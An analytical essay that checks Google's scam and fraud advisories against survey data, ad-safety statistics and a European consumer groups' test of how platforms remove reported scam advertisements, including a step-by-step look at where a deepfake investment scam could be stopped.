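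She quoted the survey accurately, but "experienced" is a vague word. For its *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), the non-profit Global Anti-Scam Alliance asked people whether various scams had "happened to you", and it counted failed attempts. The 57% therefore includes people who were not fooled, and it is lower than the share who had encountered a scam, which was 70%. The survey does support her choice of topics, since 39% of people with a scam experience reported a job scam and 38% a recovery scam.

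Estimates of the total stolen are much less certain. *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (Courington, 2025) used GASA's figure of $1 trillion in 12 months, but GASA's next estimate was $442 billion. Losses are unlikely to have halved in a year, so neither figure is very reliable.

### What AI changes

Richardson wrote in 2024 that criminals were using AI for new types of scam as well as old ones, but most of her examples are improved versions of old scams. AI helped scammers respond quickly to breaking news and made their appeals more believable. A year later she wrote that they used it to "efficiently scale and enhance their schemes". This makes fraud cheaper, because a scammer no longer needs to pay a writer and a designer for every fake charity. However, of the six frauds in the 2025 advisory, she specifically mentions criminals using AI only in recovery scams, to make websites and documents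 look genuine.

Scammers can also exploit the demand for AI without using AI themselves. They copy the name of a well-known AI service, and someone looking for a free version may install malware or give away a password.

Google uses AI to detect fraud in products such as Chrome and its Messages app. Richardson mentioned this defence throughout the 2025 advisory, but she did not say in either advisory that scammers might use Google's own models. In June 2026, Google sued a China-based phishing operation that had allegedly used Gemini to write the code behind millions of scam texts, according to This Week in Fintech (2026).

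The best available figure for AI's share of cybercrime losses is about 4%. The FBI linked AI to $893 million of the roughly $21 billion lost in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message or cloned a voice.

Many scams also work without being convincing. Courington described fraudsters who sent demands for unpaid road tolls to people in US states that have no toll roads. Scammers send so many messages that the scam can work even if nearly everyone ignores them.

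### A deepfake investment scam, from advertisement to payment

Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* describes investment frauds that use AI-made advertisements, including one featuring Elon Musk, and suspected illegal call centres. A similar fraud could start with a Google advertisement in which a deepfake of a famous businessman recommends a trading platform.

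The fraudster first needs an advertising account. Google can stop the fraud at this stage if the identity documents are false or the payment details look suspicious. *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) mentions suspicious payment details as a signal.

When the fraudster then submits the advertisement, Google's Gemini models check the account's age and behaviour, the pattern of its campaigns and the advertisement itself, according to *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026). By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new responsive search ads, a text format, and planned to extend this to other formats. A deepfake video might have had to wait for a slower check. Checking for a SynthID watermark would help only if the video carried one.

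Cloaking can defeat a review of the page behind an advertisement. Google's reviewers might see a harmless article about pensions, while users who click see a fake trading platform. A check in the user's browser is more likely to catch the scam because it examines the page the user sees. Chrome's optional Enhanced Protection mode has used an AI model on the user's device to check pages, according to GASA's *From Search to Messaging*. In October 2026, Google added a separate warning for pages it is less sure about and moved Gemini's page checks to its servers, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*.

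If the victim enters a phone number on the page, a salesperson calls. Google's Phone and Messages apps can warn Android users when a conversation starts to look like a scam. But the salesperson may move the conversation to another company's messaging app, where those warnings probably won't appear.

Finally, the salesperson may ask the victim to share their phone screen and transfer money. Google has expanded Android's safeguards against screen-sharing scams, according to *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026). This step is Google's last good chance to intervene. After the transfer, the victim depends mostly on the bank. Only 30% of people in GASA's survey who had lost money got any of it back.

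Stopping the fraud early is much better, because suspending the advertiser protects everyone who would have seen the advertisement. The later warnings protect only people who use the right browser, phone or settings and pay attention. The recovery scams described in Richardson's 2025 advisory may also target people who have already lost money.

### How well the advice has aged

In 2024 Richardson advised people to look for unnatural expressions as a possible first sign of a deepfake, because deepfakes "often have trouble making faces look totally natural". This advice becomes less useful as video generators improve, and people who have learned to look for strange faces may trust a fake whose face looks normal.

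Google's newer advice on AI impersonation relies less on examining faces. In *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, Courington (2026) told people in December to be careful when a celebrity in an advertisement creates false urgency, asks for money upfront or promises massive payouts. She suggested checking the offer against the person's verified profiles or the company's main website, which works however good the deepfake is.

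Richardson's 2024 tip to look for misspellings and odd formatting on fake websites is also out of date. In *Why AI-powered cyber fraud is winning*, written for Google Cloud, Kaganovich and Stone (2026) write that people can no longer rely on obvious red flags such as broken syntax. GASA also considers checking spelling and grammar one of the less effective ways to spot a scam, though 27% of adults in its survey did so.

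None of this shows how often people recognise a deepfake by eye. Asking people how confident they feel is a poor substitute for testing them on real and fake videos. In GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), managing director Jorij Abraham contrasted the 73% of people who felt confident of recognising scams with the nearly one quarter who had lost money. But those who lost money could all be among the 27% who did not feel confident.

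A 2026 GASA survey in 13 Asian markets is better evidence of overconfidence. In it, 66% of respondents felt confident and about 44% had interacted with a scammer, so at least a tenth must be in both groups. But interacting could mean as little as replying to a text, and the survey covered scams in general. The steady improvement of video generators therefore supports the case against looking for strange faces more than tests of human viewers do.

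In November 2025, Richardson recommended 2-Step Verification, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code, after the password. Seven months later, Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (2026) described attacks that get around it. The victim logs in through a fake page that passes the password and code to the real service. The service then issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user logged in. The attacker steals that cookie and can use the account without another code.

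Google's technical response is to tie the cookie to the user's device, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. In December, Courington advised people to use passkeys, which replace passwords and work only on the genuine website. 2-Step Verification is still worth having because it stops a thief who has only the password.

The June advisory also describes scammers who pose as police or labour ministries in countries including India, Singapore, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. They register Google accounts in bulk with official-sounding addresses and send victims meeting invitations. They then claim on a voice or video call, sometimes known as a "digital arrest", that the victim is under investigation, and demand legal fees. Google advises that real police never use third-party messaging apps to demand payment. This advice should remain useful for longer than advice about faces, because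 it will still be true as AI improves.

### Does Google's enforcement work?

For almost every fraud in her advisories, Richardson named Google policies or protections meant to stop it. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026). About 602 million of them broke the rules most closely associated with scams, and Google suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity.

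Google also claims to have blocked over 99% of rule-breaking advertisements before anyone saw them. Like Storey's 95% figure for classifiers, this covers only what Google caught, in this case the 8.3 billion advertisements. As many as 83 million of those could have run before Google removed them.

Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, down from 39.2 million in 2024, even as it blocked more advertisements, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026). Google attributes the drop to more precise enforcement, with 80% fewer mistaken suspensions. Fewer mistakes can't easily account for the whole drop, because about 18 million of the 2024 suspensions, or nearly half, would have to have been mistakes. Better checks on new advertisers may have kept more fraudsters from opening accounts, but Google may also have become more lenient.

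The 90% fall in user reports of celebrity scam advertisements in 2024 is better evidence that the policy worked, since it doesn't depend only on what Google's software caught. But the company's 2025 report has no comparable figure. In December 2026 Courington wrote only that Google had suspended "hundreds of thousands" of accounts since changing its impersonation policy in 2024. Google had already reported more than 700,000 suspensions for that first year, so we can't tell from her statement how many followed.

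The most direct outside test comes from BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations. For its *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), consumer groups sent Meta, TikTok and Google reports of financial advertisements they considered clearly illegal, and recorded the responses. Google removed 18 of the 30 advertisements reported to it (60%), rejected seven reports and ignored five. Meta removed 29% and TikTok about 21%.

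Thirty advertisements are too few to show much about Google as a whole. BEUC attributed the small number to limited resources. The groups also chose the advertisements themselves, and their published Google examples are mostly for loans and crypto rather than deepfakes. But these advertisements had already been reported to Google, so failing to remove 12 of them is a poor result unless the groups misjudged many of them.

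Google did worse at removing the advertisers themselves. By the end of March 2026, it had removed three of the 20 advertisers the groups had reported. PAYDAY LOANS LTD remained, although Google had taken down three of its advertisements. The groups also found that advertisers who had passed Google's identity check could still run fraudulent advertisements.

According to BEUC, the German consumer federation vzbv examined 650 fake-shop websites and found that half had advertised on Google or Meta. The five with the most views had appeared at least 134 million times on Google's platforms, which suggests that a few missed advertisers can reach a very large audience.

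In May 2026 BEUC and 29 of its members filed complaints with the European Commission and national regulators, accusing all three companies of breaking the Digital Services Act. According to Cyprus Mail's *Google defends advertising safety record after Cyprus and EU scam complaints* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the complaint distorted how the company fights fraud and repeated that Google blocks over 99% of rule-breaking advertisements before they run. The complaint was largely about what Google does with the advertisements that get through, which the 99% figure doesn't address.
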